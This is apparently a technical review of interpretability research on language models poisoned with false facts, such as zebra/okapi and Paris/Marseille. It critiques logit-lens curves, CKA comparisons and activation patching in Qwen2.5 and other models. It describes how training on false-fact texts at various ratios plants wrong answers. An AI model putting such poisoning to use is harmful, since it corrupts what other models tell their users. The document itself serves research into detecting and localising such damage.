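This question is also unusually clear-cut. Churina and colleagues list it among the questions whose answers changed most readily under poisoning, and its gap of 16 is about twice the average shift. They caution that only the late drop, not the details of the middle layers, generalises to the other questions.

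### Zebra against okapi

On another question, about the horse-like animal with black and white stripes, the planted answer, "okapi", takes the lead much earlier. Both checkpoints favour "zebra" to a similar degree in layers 0 to 8. Around layer 9, the poisoned model's preference switches to "okapi", and the final layers increase that lead.

If the inversion at layer 9 is correct, the false answer is ahead in about three-quarters of the model's layers, whereas on the cheetah question the true answer is still ahead two-thirds of the way through.

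In the first version of their paper, from October 2025, Churina and colleagues presented these as two separate patterns, "mid-processing corruption" for the zebra and "late-stage belief erosion" for the cheetah. The revised version emphasizes the late drop because that pattern appears in the averages. But we can't tell from one published example of each how many of the 52 questions resemble the zebra. It would help to record the layer after which the false answer stays ahead for each question, then plot how many questions fall at each layer.

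The comparison with step 100 has its own weakness, because training may already have affected the model at that step. Churina and colleagues treat this checkpoint as healthy and use it as the reference for both animals, but the model could have seen up to 400 training texts by then, or about eight for each fact. In a separate test, a 3B model trained at a 90% ratio had already answered "okapi" by step 100, and another trained at 50% had named the Lusitania instead of the Titanic as the supposedly unsinkable ship. These runs used different ratios, so they don't prove that the reference model for the zebra curve was already affected, but step 100 may not match the original model and needs to be checked against it. The average final difference at that step was also only +0.51, which is low for facts this well known and is another reason to measure the original model's curve.

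### Opposite cases in one average

At the end of full poisoning, the median difference at the final layer was −9.75, and the mean was −7.3. This means that for half of the questions, the false answer's first token was at least 17,000 times as probable as the true answer's. The other half must have averaged −4.85 or higher to bring the mean up to −7.3. The standard deviation was about 6, and Churina and colleagues note that some questions resisted the poisoning while others changed severely. A single line on a graph doesn't show this variation between questions.

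Averaging obscures the poisoned answers most at a ratio of 10%, where the model gave the planted answer to only 8% of the questions, or about four out of 52. It answered 64% correctly and gave some other reply to 28%. The true answers dominated the average, so it was positive in every layer. Churina and colleagues think that for the few poisoned answers, the preference probably dropped steeply in the late layers, as it did at higher ratios, but they acknowledge that the averages would hide this.

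The published figures, a mean of +3 to +4 and a standard deviation of 3 to 4, could completely hide a few inverted facts. Suppose, as an invented example, that 48 questions end at +5 and four end at −10. The mean is +3.8 and the standard deviation is 4.0. If instead 40 questions end at +2 and twelve at +10, the mean is again +3.8 and the standard deviation is 3.4. Both sets fit the published figures, but the first contains four strongly inverted facts, while in the second the model still favours the truth on every question. Separate curves for the questions the model answered correctly and those it got wrong would distinguish the two.

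Averages near zero in the middle layers are ambiguous for the same reason. The lens may show no preference for most questions, or strong preferences in opposite directions may cancel. The standard deviations of 3 to 6 suggest a good deal of cancelling. Some questions may also score exactly zero because their true and false answers begin with the same token. One published example asks for the date of President Kennedy's assassination, with 1963 as the true answer and 1965 as the false one, and a tokenizer that splits numbers into digits would give both the same first token.

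### Comparing the whole vectors

Churina and colleagues also compared the vectors as a whole, using linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. This measures whether inputs that have similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in another. If $X$ and $Y$ are tables with one row per input, holding the two models' vectors after subtracting the average row, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

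where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of vectors are the same apart from a rotation and an overall change of scale, and it falls towards 0 as they lose their common structure.

At all four ratios, similarity between the clean and poisoned checkpoints dropped sharply in the earliest layers and again in the final layers. The layers in between were more stable. Full poisoning changed the earliest layers much more than the mixed ratios did.

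This conflicts with Churina and colleagues' description of the early layers as universally stable, which they base on the logit differences. The vectors in those layers changed, although the average difference between the two answers generally stayed near zero in layers where the lens can decode little. Under full poisoning, even the average at layer 0 changed, from −3.1 at step 100 to within 0.4 of zero at the end. Changes in the token vectors themselves must have caused this.

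Stable CKA in the middle layers is also weak evidence that the preference there stayed the same. CKA ignores rotations, so it could stay at 1 even if the vectors turned from the direction of "zebra" to that of "okapi". It also reflects all the structure in the vectors, most of which may be unrelated to the answer, so a small change in one important direction could reverse the preference while hardly affecting CKA.

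### Evidence from other models

Outside the Qwen2.5 family, there appear to be no published curves showing the true answer's score minus the false answer's at each layer after training on false facts. The closest work measures something slightly different.

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, continued pre-training GPT-2 XL, OPT-2.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B on short biographies of invented people. Of these people, 1,000 had two biographies that disagreed on one point, such as the person's university, and another 1,000 had one biography each. They also trained a clean version of each model without the contradicting biographies. This is a closer control than the early checkpoint used in *Layer of Truth*.

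They then applied the logit lens to prompts such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of" and calculated the entropy of the predictions at each layer:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and, with logarithms to base 2, it is 1 if two tokens share it equally. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the entropy of both versions fell together until layer 40. From there it continued towards 0 in the clean model but rose towards 1 in the model with conflicting biographies. Pham and colleagues report a similar pattern in all four models and conclude that the conflict arises in the final few layers.

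This supports the idea that competition between two learned answers becomes visible late, with a proper control and in several model families. But entropy doesn't show which answer is more probable. A model that had fully adopted a false answer would have entropy as low as one that had kept the true answer. The experiment also resembles a 50% poison ratio more than full poisoning. And since the people in the biographies were invented, neither university was a long-established fact that the other had to replace. Pham and colleagues also used real-world facts from a dataset of knowledge conflicts, but the detailed entropy curves for GPT-2 XL come from the biographies.

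A late jump can also occur without training on false data. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) tested an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, on prompts that contained a false statement. The logit lens showed practically no signal for either the true or the false answer in the first 15 layers, and about half of each answer's final logit value appeared in the last layer. The timing of a change on a lens curve therefore partly reflects how the model normally builds its output. Poisoning may change which answer has the higher logit at that point without causing the late jump.

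The one layer-by-layer study of trained-in false facts in Qwen3-8B, a newer member of the Qwen family, looks for signs of doubt instead of the two answers. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* includes 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents that treat one false fact as true. The researchers put a false fact in the prompt and used the Jacobian lens to count how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false" or "wrong", in English or Chinese. Averaged over layers 16 to 28, the count just after the fact was 0.534 in the original model. In a model trained on that fact, it was 0.006, about the same as the original model's 0.007 for true facts.

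In these middle layers, the trained models processed their own false fact without the words indicating falsity that appear in the original. The absence of these words is only weak evidence that the true answer is gone. Part of the drop also wasn't specific to that fact, since the count was 0.324, well below 0.534, when the trained models read false facts they hadn't been trained on.

### Retrieval intact, maintenance lost

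Churina and colleagues call the pattern in the cheetah curve a "belief maintenance failure". In their account, the poisoned model retrieves the correct answer in its early layers and partly processes it in the middle ones, but doesn't preserve it through the final layers. They suggest that poisoning leaves the stored knowledge largely intact and mainly affects the parts of the model that select and format the answer, perhaps particular attention heads or MLP layers.

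"Cheetah" stays ahead through layer 24 and then loses within a few layers. They argue that simply overwriting the fact should have damaged all the layers evenly instead. The averages at ratios of 50% and above also fall mostly near the end, which they take as evidence that the same late layers are vulnerable across many facts. They think that the initial retrieval of "zebra" still works, because the two checkpoints agree up to layer 8, and that a later stage of processing fails, in this case in the middle of the model.

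The argument depends on treating a positive lens reading in an early layer as evidence of retrieval. But in Agarwal's transplants in an unpoisoned Qwen2.5-3B, the subject took effect at the final position only around layer 32. Churina and colleagues described the two patterns as suggestive in the first version of their paper and called for causal tests. In the revised version, they added experiments that patch activations between checkpoints.

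## Deciding whether the true answer was never retrieved or was lost later

Two poisoned models can end with the same preference for "Marseille" even if "Paris" scored higher at an earlier layer in only one of them. A lens curve may show this difference. But a lead for "Paris" can also come from a bias in the lens, and a missing lead can mean that the answer can't yet be decoded with the lens. Anyone labelling a case as failed retrieval or failed preservation should therefore decide in advance which readings count and what to compare them with.

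### A six-layer example

In this invented example, researchers compare a truthful control with two poisoned models, each with six layers. After each layer, they measure the logit difference between "Paris" and "Marseille" at the final position.

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful control | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
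| Failed retrieval | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −3.5 |
| Failed preservation | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 | −3.5 |

Both poisoned models end 8 points below the control, at a difference of −3.5, which makes "Marseille" about 33 times as probable as "Paris". In the failed-retrieval model, "Paris" never leads by more than 0.2, and the gap to the control widens gradually, from 0 to 0.4, 1.0, 2.5, 5.5 and 8.0. The failed-preservation model matches the control through layer 4, where "Paris" is about seven times as probable as "Marseille", but its difference then falls by 5.5 points in two layers.

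Real curves are noisier, so the labels depend on how large a lead has to be before it counts. A rough threshold is the largest difference between the curves of two truthful models trained with different random seeds. If that difference is 0.8, the control has a clear lead from layer 3 onwards, the failed-preservation model has one at layers 3 and 4, and the failed-retrieval model never has one. If it is 2.5, the control's lead only becomes clear at layer 5, where both poisoned models already favour "Marseille", so the same curves couldn't show which failure had occurred.

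### Criteria for each verdict

The comparison only makes sense for a fact that the original model knew and that the truthful control still gets right by a clear margin. The poisoned model must also clearly prefer the false answer at the output. For such a fact, these rules seem a reasonable standard:

| Verdict | Truthful control, final position | Poisoned model, final position | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
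| Failed retrieval | Clear lead for the true answer in several layers before the last | No clear lead for the true answer in any layer | An unpoisoned model can't get the true answer from the poisoned model's subject vector |
| Failed preservation | Clear lead in several layers before the last | Clear lead in at least two consecutive layers, then a lasting lead for the false answer | The early lead is specific to this question |
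| Undecided | No clear lead until the poisoned model already favours the false answer | Any curve | The same verdict applies if two lenses disagree or a test in this column is missing |

The curve above "is" looks the same whether the "France" vector has stopped supplying the capital or the attention heads have stopped extracting it. Retrieval has failed only in the first case, so identifying that failure requires a test at the subject's position.

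A lead for "Paris" in the poisoned model needs checking too, because some pairs of answers score differently after any prompt. Researchers can score the same two cities after "The capital of Japan is" and subtract:

$$S^l = D^l(\text{France}) - D^l(\text{Japan})$$

Both terms compare "Paris" with "Marseille" at layer $l$. A lead for "Paris" that remains after the subtraction is specific to France. The lead should also last at least two layers, since "Paris" could lead by chance at any one of the model's 36 layers.

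It also helps to score "Paris" against a French city that the poisoned texts never mention, such as Lyon. In the failed-retrieval model, "Paris" scores 0.5 below "Marseille" at layer 4. "Paris" may be level with "Lyon", but it could also be 2.0 ahead of "Lyon", with "Marseille" 2.5 ahead. In the second case, the model has retrieved the capital, but a slightly stronger false answer arrived at the same time, so the model never had a preference for "Paris" to preserve. It seems safest to count this case as undecided until an intervention shows what each part of the model contributes.

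### Late reversals caused by false text in the prompt

Late layers can overturn a correct answer even in an unpoisoned model. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models worked examples with wrong labels. In a toy task, for example, every vegetable in the prompt might be labeled "sport" before the model has to label another vegetable. They tested 11 models on this toy task and on 14 text-classification datasets, with up to 40 examples per prompt, and used the logit lens to see which label ranked highest after each layer.

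In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were correct or incorrect. It then diverged sharply, rising with correct examples and falling with incorrect ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the gap reached half its final size between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. To test whether the later layers were responsible, the researchers zeroed the outputs of different parts of the model after layer 16. The table gives GPT-J's average accuracy over the 14 datasets.

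| GPT-J | Wrong examples | Correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| No layers after 16 | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| No attention heads after 16 | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| No MLP blocks after 16 | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Removing the late layers raised accuracy by ten points, and removing only their attention heads worked almost as well. The false labels therefore seem to act partly through late attention. But even without the late layers, accuracy with wrong examples was 16.3 points lower than with correct ones, compared with 28.1 points lower in the full model. More than half of the damage was already present at layer 16, so late layers overturning a right answer can explain only part of it. Removing late layers also helped much less in other models, raising accuracy by less than three points in GPT-2 XL and less than one in GPT-NeoX, with a standard error of about 1.5 on each average.

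Halawi and colleagues then removed five attention heads from GPT-J that attended to the labels of similar earlier examples. This closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on average, while removing five random heads barely helped. They had picked the heads using only the toy task, but the effect carried over to the other datasets.

These heads copy false labels from the prompt. A poisoned model answering an ordinary question has no false label to copy, so it would need another mechanism. The experiment does show that a late reversal can happen and that a lens can detect it. It also shows that a control is necessary. Stopping early improved accuracy on most datasets even when all the examples were correct, so some loss of accuracy in the late layers is apparently normal.

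Halawi and colleagues preferred the logit lens to a trained probe because any answer found with the lens is encoded along a direction that the model's own output step uses. A probe doesn't guarantee this. By this argument, detecting "Paris" in a poisoned model with a probe wouldn't be enough to show that earlier layers favored "Paris", as failed preservation requires.

### Two answers that grow together

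False text in the prompt can also make a model prefer the false answer without any reversal. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model preferred the false answer in 96% of them. At the final position, the scores of both answers rose steadily, from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end. The false answer scored higher after the fifth layer, and the gap kept growing.

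In the second sentence, the first MLP block raised the score of the true answer, "Apple", from 0.9 to 1.93 at the subject's position. The false answer's score rose too, so "Apple" never has a clear lead, and we might call this failed retrieval if we looked only at the logit difference. The two answers seem to have been retrieved together, although we would need to check the score of a neutral company name to rule out a rise shared by all tokens. Ortu and colleagues also found that the heads that helped the true answer worked mainly by lowering the false answer's score. A poisoned model could similarly lose the true answer "Paris" if it lost whatever normally lowers the score of "Marseille", even if its support for "Paris" stayed the same.

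For some of these prompts, the model may have had no true answer to lose. Ortu and colleagues say they kept only facts that the model completed correctly. But *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, a reproduction of their work, found that GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts without the "Redefine" sentence. The main results held up after stricter filtering. In Pythia-6.9B, though, the reproduction found no support for the claim that the fact is encoded at the subject's position.

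The reproduction also replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", and the false answer's score fell markedly, which means much of that score had come from copying the repeated sentence.

An instruction can also suppress a known fact. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2 chat models not to say the correct answer. The odds of that answer fell more than a thousandfold on average, and in the 7B model about 35 of 1,057 components were enough to cause the drop.

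### Known facts that a model gets wrong

A model can also fail on a fact it has learned even when the prompt contains no false text, which is closer to the situation of a poisoned model. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked Llama2-7B-chat about the same facts in up to four wordings and looked for facts it got right in one wording and wrong in another. It completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but when asked "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied that this was "not clear from the provided biographical information".

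The researchers used the logit lens to measure how often the true answer's first token ranked first at each layer before the output. For each relation, such as profession or capital, they took the rate at the layer where this happened most often, then averaged these peak rates across relations.

| Highest rate at any one layer | Model answered correctly | Model answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| True answer ranked first | 77.6% | 31.3% |
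| True answer in the top five | 93.2% | 56.7% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that in most of the wrong cases the model never extracted the fact, while in some it extracted the fact but then suppressed it. This suggests that both failures occur in the same unpoisoned model, but the share of each is uncertain. The true answer can reach its best rank at different layers for different prompts, so it could have ranked first at some layer in well over 31% of the wrong cases. For relations with few possible answers, such as the continent a place belongs to, the true answer may also rank first by chance.

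The column for correct answers gives an idea of how often the lens misses a successful retrieval. Even at the best layer, the lens failed to rank the true answer first in 22% of the cases that the model answered correctly. Such a failure alone therefore doesn't show that the model never retrieved the answer.

Most of the late suppression seems to come from MLP blocks. When the model answered wrongly, some information about the true answer appeared around layer 20 of 32, but MLP blocks near the end suppressed it and promoted the wrong output. In Halawi and colleagues' GPT-J experiments, however, attention heads caused most of the damage in the late layers, as expected when the model has to copy the false answer from the prompt. Late reversals therefore need not all have the same cause.

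These errors also differ somewhat from those of a poisoned model. In a hand-sorted sample of about 200, only around half named a wrong entity. The others were vague or irrelevant, so there may have been no single false answer competing with the true one.

In a third kind of conflict, the prompt contains the correct answer but the model's stored knowledge is wrong. For example, a retrieved document gives 1980 as the start of the right-to-buy scheme, but the model answers 1979. In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) tracked the correct answer's rank through the layers in 500 such conflicts. In 282 cases (56%), it ranked first at some layer but wasn't the final prediction. It reached first place in the middle layers and lost it later in 154 of these cases, and held first place until the last layer in the other 128. Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to late MLP blocks that overwrite information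 from the prompt with the model's stored knowledge.

This resembles poisoning in that a false answer stored in the weights outranks the true one in late layers. But the true answer came from the prompt, so its loss is weak evidence about whether a model can retrieve a true fact from its own weights and then lose it. The count of 282 also relies on a loose criterion, since it includes cases where the right answer ranked first in only one layer. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes in rank may be part of normal reasoning. It would help to know how often a wrong answer briefly ranks first when the model goes on to answer correctly.

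### When the middle layers are wrong and the output is right

*Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) describes the opposite pattern, in which models' middle layers favour the wrong answer and their late layers correct it. The main test used 278 pairs of prompts that differ only in a word or phrase that reverses the meaning. An invented example is "The lamp is on, so the room is" and "The lamp is not on, so the room is", with "bright" and "dark" as the candidate answers.

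For each prompt, Deng took the difference between the two answers' scores at every layer, and then subtracted one prompt's difference from the other's:

$$\text{DiD}^l = D^l(\text{lamp on}) - D^l(\text{lamp not on})$$

This cancels any general preference for "bright" over "dark", much as subtracting the reading for Japan cancels any general preference for one of the two French cities. Deng then recorded the "wrong-dip" and the commit depth. The wrong-dip is the furthest the curve goes in the direction opposite to the model's final answer, between 25% and 90% of the model's depth. The commit depth is the last point at which the curve still disagrees with that answer.

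All the models in the main comparison got at least 97% of the pairs right, but many had dips. To check whether the dips were an artefact of the lens, Deng copied vectors from the middle layers into a neutral prompt and measured whether they pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Llama's dip was 0.72 with the raw logit lens but 0.023 with the transplant. The two tests may not be on exactly the same scale, since a transplanted vector passes through further layers before the output, but their results clearly differ on whether Llama's middle layers are wrong to any important degree. In a separate comparison of similar-sized models, the transplant gave 0.02 for Llama and 0.30 for Qwen2.5, so the effect seems real in Qwen2.5.

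Deng's tuned-lens results depended heavily on the training text. The dip shrank when the lens was trained on the same kind of prompts and returned when it was trained on general text. Deng thinks the first lens had learned to correct the effect it was supposed to measure. A tuned lens trained on questions about the poisoned facts could fail in the same way.

If the late layers correct errors, weakening them should mainly harm answers to the prompts with large dips. Deng removed the contribution of the last 15% of layers in Qwen2.5-7B and compared the third of pairs with the largest dips to the third with the smallest. On the pairs involving negation, 11.0% of the large-dip answers changed and none of the small-dip answers did. On a second set of 200 pairs, which tested who did what to whom, the rates were 29.3% and 3.4%. This is stronger evidence of late correction than the curves alone,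 because a maximum over many layers will pick up some noise even if there is no real dip.

Deng's tasks show that a model with a negative reading in its middle layers may still answer correctly. Because the tasks require combining words in the prompt, they don't show that recalled facts also go through a wrong phase. But if an unpoisoned model also favours "Marseille" at layer 15 and corrects this later, the same reading in a poisoned model is not evidence that retrieval failed. The poisoning may instead have disabled the late step that normally raises "Paris" above "Marseille". Comparing each layer with the truthful control helps avoid mistaking this for failed retrieval.

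### Does "Layer of Truth" show failed preservation?

By these criteria, the averages that Churina and colleagues report don't establish whether the true answer was never retrieved or was lost later. The checkpoint they use as a healthy reference has almost no average preference for the truth in its middle layers, so the averages show little retrieval for the late layers to preserve. Retrieval may still be visible on individual questions.

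The lens may also make the damage look later than it is. Gao's MechLens experiments found that most answers in Qwen2.5-7B didn't reach the top ten before the last layer even without poisoning. Suppose that in the six-layer example the lens can't read either city before layer 5. The readings would then be:

| Model | Layers 1–4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed retrieval | 0 | −2.0 | −3.5 |
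| Failed preservation | 0 | −0.5 | −3.5 |

Both curves now stay flat and then fall at the end, as the published averages do. Damage to the "France" vector in layer 5 of a 36-layer model could also produce this shape, because the damage would become visible only after attention moved information about France to the final position.

Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that this problem occurs in practice. In their Llama model, the wrong answers appeared only in the last two layers with the logit lens, but before layer 20 with the tuned lens. Even allowing for the tuned lens's tendency to show answers too early, the two lenses would place the start of the same error at very different layers. Churina and colleagues used only the logit lens.

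Late damage on the curve can occur whether the model never retrieved the fact or lost it later. They argue that if poisoning had simply overwritten the fact, all layers should show the damage evenly, but this doesn't follow. In the failed-retrieval row of the six-layer example, the gap to the control grows from 0 to 8 although the model never retrieves "Paris". The control gains most of its lead in the later layers, so a model without the fact falls furthest behind there.

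The question about the fastest animal is better evidence, because in the poisoned model "cheetah" still leads "tiger" by 2 or 3 points at layer 24, before "tiger" overtakes it. This would meet the rule for failed preservation if the lead were specific to the question. But "cheetah" is already 18 points ahead at layer 0, and that starting vector remains part of the sum in every later layer, so some of the lead at layer 24 may come from it. Measuring the lead after an unrelated question would show how much.

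The same check matters even more for "zebra" and "okapi", where the evidence for intact retrieval comes from layers 0 to 8. In Agarwal's unpoisoned Qwen2.5-3B, even the relation didn't take effect at the final position until around layer 16. The prompts there were of a different kind, so the exact layer may differ here, but a lead for "zebra" at layer 8 could easily reflect a bias toward that word over "okapi" rather than retrieval.

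Churina and colleagues' suggestion that stored knowledge may stay largely intact also fits poorly with their abstract, which says that misinformation "replaces internal factual representations". They support this stronger claim partly by showing that poisoned models gave coherent reasons for their false answers, such as that helium has four protons. But the prompt in that test already contained the false answer and asked the model to explain it, so a model could comply without having lost the true fact.

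Even so, failed preservation remains a plausible explanation for some questions. The cheetah curve ends at −11.5 in the poisoned model, compared with +4.5 at the earlier checkpoint, so the poisoned model's late layers must be adding strong support for "tiger" or strong opposition to "cheetah". A leftover bias towards "cheetah" can't explain that. The order in which the averages changed also fits failed preservation. By step 1,161 of full poisoning, the final difference had fallen by more than 5 points, while the averages at layers 24 and 25 were still slightly positive. The false answers therefore first became visible near the output, whatever had happened to the true ones.

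There is also some reason to expect this from Qwen2.5 in particular. When Deng trained models to reverse a preference, more of the old preference survived in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B than in those of Llama-3-8B. Halawi, Jiang and their colleagues also found that late layers in unpoisoned models can override a correct answer that is visible in earlier layers.

Churina and colleagues could narrow this down without training another model. The curves of their unpoisoned 3B control for the 52 questions would show whether the true answer has a clear lead before layer 25 in an undamaged model. A question would be a good candidate for failed preservation if the true answer has such a lead in both models but no similar lead after an unrelated prompt. If the control shows no lead that early, settling the matter for this model will require interventions rather than the logit lens.

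## Testing the location by intervening on activations and weights

A lens curve shows where "Marseille" overtakes "Paris", but not which part of the poisoned model causes the change. To find out, researchers replace either activations, the vectors a model computes for one prompt, or weights, which it uses for every prompt, and check whether the answer changes. Churina and colleagues replaced activations in poisoned Qwen2.5 models and found the largest improvements close to the output. This is consistent with the late drop in their lens curves, but it is weak evidence that the damage is there, because a clean vector inserted just before the output would bring back "Paris" almost regardless of where the damage was.

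### Patching a poisoned model

Activation patching replaces a vector in one run with the vector from another run. Causal tracing does this within one model, using a prompt with and without noise. To study poisoning, researchers can give two models the same prompt and move vectors between them:

1. Run the truthful control on "The capital of France is" and save its vectors.
2. Run the poisoned model on the same prompt and record the logit difference, say −3.5.
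3. Run the poisoned model again, but replace its vector at one position and layer with the control's. The poisoned weights compute everything after that.
4. Record the new difference. If it is +1.0, the patch gained 4.5 points.

The reverse patch puts a vector from the poisoned model into the control to test whether that vector is enough to produce "Marseille". The two directions can give different results. If the poisoned model has two routes that can each produce "Marseille", restoring only one won't bring back "Paris", but patching the poisoned vector from one route into the control could make it output "Marseille".

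The choice of position matters as much as the direction.

| Patch | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Control's "France" vector into the poisoned model | "Paris" returns | The poisoned model can still extract the capital and preserve it |
| Poisoned "France" vector into the control | "Paris" stays | The poisoned "France" vector still supplies the capital |
| Control's "is" vector into the poisoned model, at a middle layer | "Paris" returns | The later poisoned layers can preserve the answer |

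Patching "France" in a single early layer isn't quite enough for the first two tests, because the receiving model's own weights process the patched vector in all the layers above. Researchers can instead replace the keys and values at "France" in every layer, since attention at "is" gets information from "France" only through them. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) uses this kind of replacement to compare models before and after further training. Its review of related work also cites a finding that whether a transfer succeeds can depend on its direction and on what is being transferred, such as knowledge or refusal.

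Patching in both directions can locate a difference between models quite precisely. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared a base OLMo 2 model with its fine-tuned version on textbook summaries. The base model scored −0.12 on the paper's measure and the fine-tuned one scored −0.50. Swapping the models' vectors at the summary's positions changed little in either direction at any of the 12 layers tested, but swapping them at the positions after the summary transferred the whole difference between the models. At layer 14, this second swap lowered the base model's score to −0.59 and raised the fine-tuned model's to −0.02, so the models differed in how they used the text after reading it.

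But a model patched with another model's vectors can behave like neither of them. In another comparison in the same work, a patched base model fell to −0.48, while the fine-tuned model that supplied the vectors was only at −0.04. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) lists known causes of misleading patches, including vectors unlike any the receiving model normally produces and interventions that activate a pathway the model doesn't otherwise use.

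Researchers can also patch in an irrelevant vector as a control. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) did this with Llama-3.2-3B after training it on new facts, using questions that required the model to combine a new fact with another one. Copying the subject's vector from one layer to another raised the score from 0.126 to 0.404, but an irrelevant vector also raised it, to 0.207. Almost 30% of the gain may therefore have come from the disturbance alone.

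The same work patched the subject's position in Qwen2.5-3B, which matches the size and family of a model Churina and colleagues studied. Patching in a subject vector from the simple question used to teach a fact also helped the model with the harder question. Qwen2.5-3B can therefore hold a newly trained fact at the subject's position, well before the output. However, these facts didn't have to replace a well-known answer.

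### Results in the Qwen2.5 models

Churina and colleagues patched only from a clean model into a poisoned one, and always at the final position. They measured the change in $\Delta LL$, the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the false one.

| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 24 | 36 |
| Layers with the largest average gains | 19–24 | 29–36 |
| Best window of adjacent layers | 20–23 | 33–36 |
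| Largest average gain | about 2.0 | about 4.3 |
| Correlation between initial preference and gain | −0.58 | −0.74 |

Patching early layers had hardly any effect, and the gains grew towards the output. According to the abstract, patching restored up to 56.8% of answers. This can't be a share of all 52 questions, since 29 would be 55.8% and 30 would be 57.7%. It may cover only the questions on which the poisoned model preferred the false answer, as either 21 out of 37 or 25 out of 44 would round to 56.8%.

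It's also unclear how much had to change for a question to count as improved. One graph counts improved questions with a threshold of 0.5. If that means a gain of 0.5, a question could go from −7.3 to −6.8 and count as improved while the model still gave the false answer.

The correlations come from the same 52 questions. The graphs plot the initial logit difference against the largest gain from patching, so a negative correlation means that strongly poisoned questions gained more. Churina and colleagues interpret the correlations the opposite way, saying that patching helps less when the model strongly prefers the false answer.

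Even that result follows almost automatically from the definition of the gain, which is the patched value minus the initial one. If a patch moved every question to +2, a question that started at −10 would gain 12 points and one that started at −1 would gain 3. The two correlations also can't establish Churina and colleagues' claim that the relationship is steeper in the larger model, because a correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep it is.

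### Why late patches nearly always work

Suppose researchers replace the poisoned model's whole vector at the final position, after the last layer, with the control model's. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain, so the poisoned model must give the control's answer unless training changed those weights a lot. The patch would succeed whether poisoning had damaged layer 2 or layer 35.

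The invented six-layer models from earlier show how this affects the layers before the last. The control ended at +4.5 and both poisoned models at −3.5. If every later layer adds the same amount after a patch as it did before, patching the final position gives these differences:

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed retrieval | −3.5 | −3.1 | −2.5 | −1.0 | +2.0 | +4.5 |
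| Failed preservation | −3.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 | +0.5 | +4.5 |

Patching at layers 5 and 6 restores "Paris" in both models, so it doesn't distinguish failed retrieval from failed preservation. Patching at layers 2 to 4 is more informative. At those layers, the control's vector already contains something that the failed-retrieval model's vector lacks, but it still matches the failed-preservation model's vector, so swapping those two has no effect.

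Under this assumption, the gain from a patch at layer $l$ is simply

$$\text{gain}^l = D^l_{\text{control}} - D^l_{\text{poisoned}}$$

which is the gap between the two lens curves at that layer. If the lens curves separate near the end, the patches must also work best near the end. The patches then repeat what the lens has already shown and don't test it independently.

A real layer's output depends on the vector it receives, so the earliest layer at which a patch succeeds can provide new information. If a clean vector at layer 20 of the 3B model restored "Paris", layers 21 to 36 would be able to preserve a correct answer despite their poisoned weights. If no patch before layer 35 worked, the late layers might be replacing the correct answer, or attention might still be retrieving "Marseille" from the "France" position, which the patch didn't change.

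The lack of effect in early layers is also expected. In Agarwal's tests of Qwen2.5-3B, the subject affected the final position only in layers near the output, so a clean vector from above "is" at layer 10 would contain little about France and couldn't repair the answer, even if the damage to the "France" vector was already complete.

Churina and colleagues also found that patching several adjacent layers didn't consistently work better than patching the best single layer. They take this to mean that replacing one critical layer is about as good as replacing its neighbours too. But if the patch replaces whole vectors at the final position, the last replacement overwrites the earlier ones, so patching layers 33 to 36 has exactly the same effect as patching layer 36 alone. The comparison is only informative if they replaced something smaller, such as the output each layer adds.

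The size of the gains suggests they may have done so. Under full poisoning, the average final difference fell by about 7.8 between step 100 and the end of training. If the clean vectors came from step 100, replacing the whole vector at layer 36 should have recovered most of that, but the largest average gain in the 3B model was 4.3. Churina and colleagues may have patched less than the whole vector or used other checkpoints, or the output weights may have changed as well.

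They interpret the patches as evidence that the late layers are involved in expressing the answer, but not as proof that those layers are necessary at every position.

### Early changes that final-position patches can't test

The CKA similarity between clean and poisoned vectors fell in the earliest layers as well as the last ones, which is a reason to look beyond the late layers. Churina and colleagues stress that CKA remained high overall and treat this as support for a localised change.

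The early drop may be harmless, since thousands of short texts in the style of social media posts could change how a model represents common words without affecting its knowledge of France. Alternatively, the poisoned model may process "France" differently from the start. Patching at "France" could distinguish these possibilities, but patching at the final position can't, because an early change at "France" reaches that position only later, through attention.

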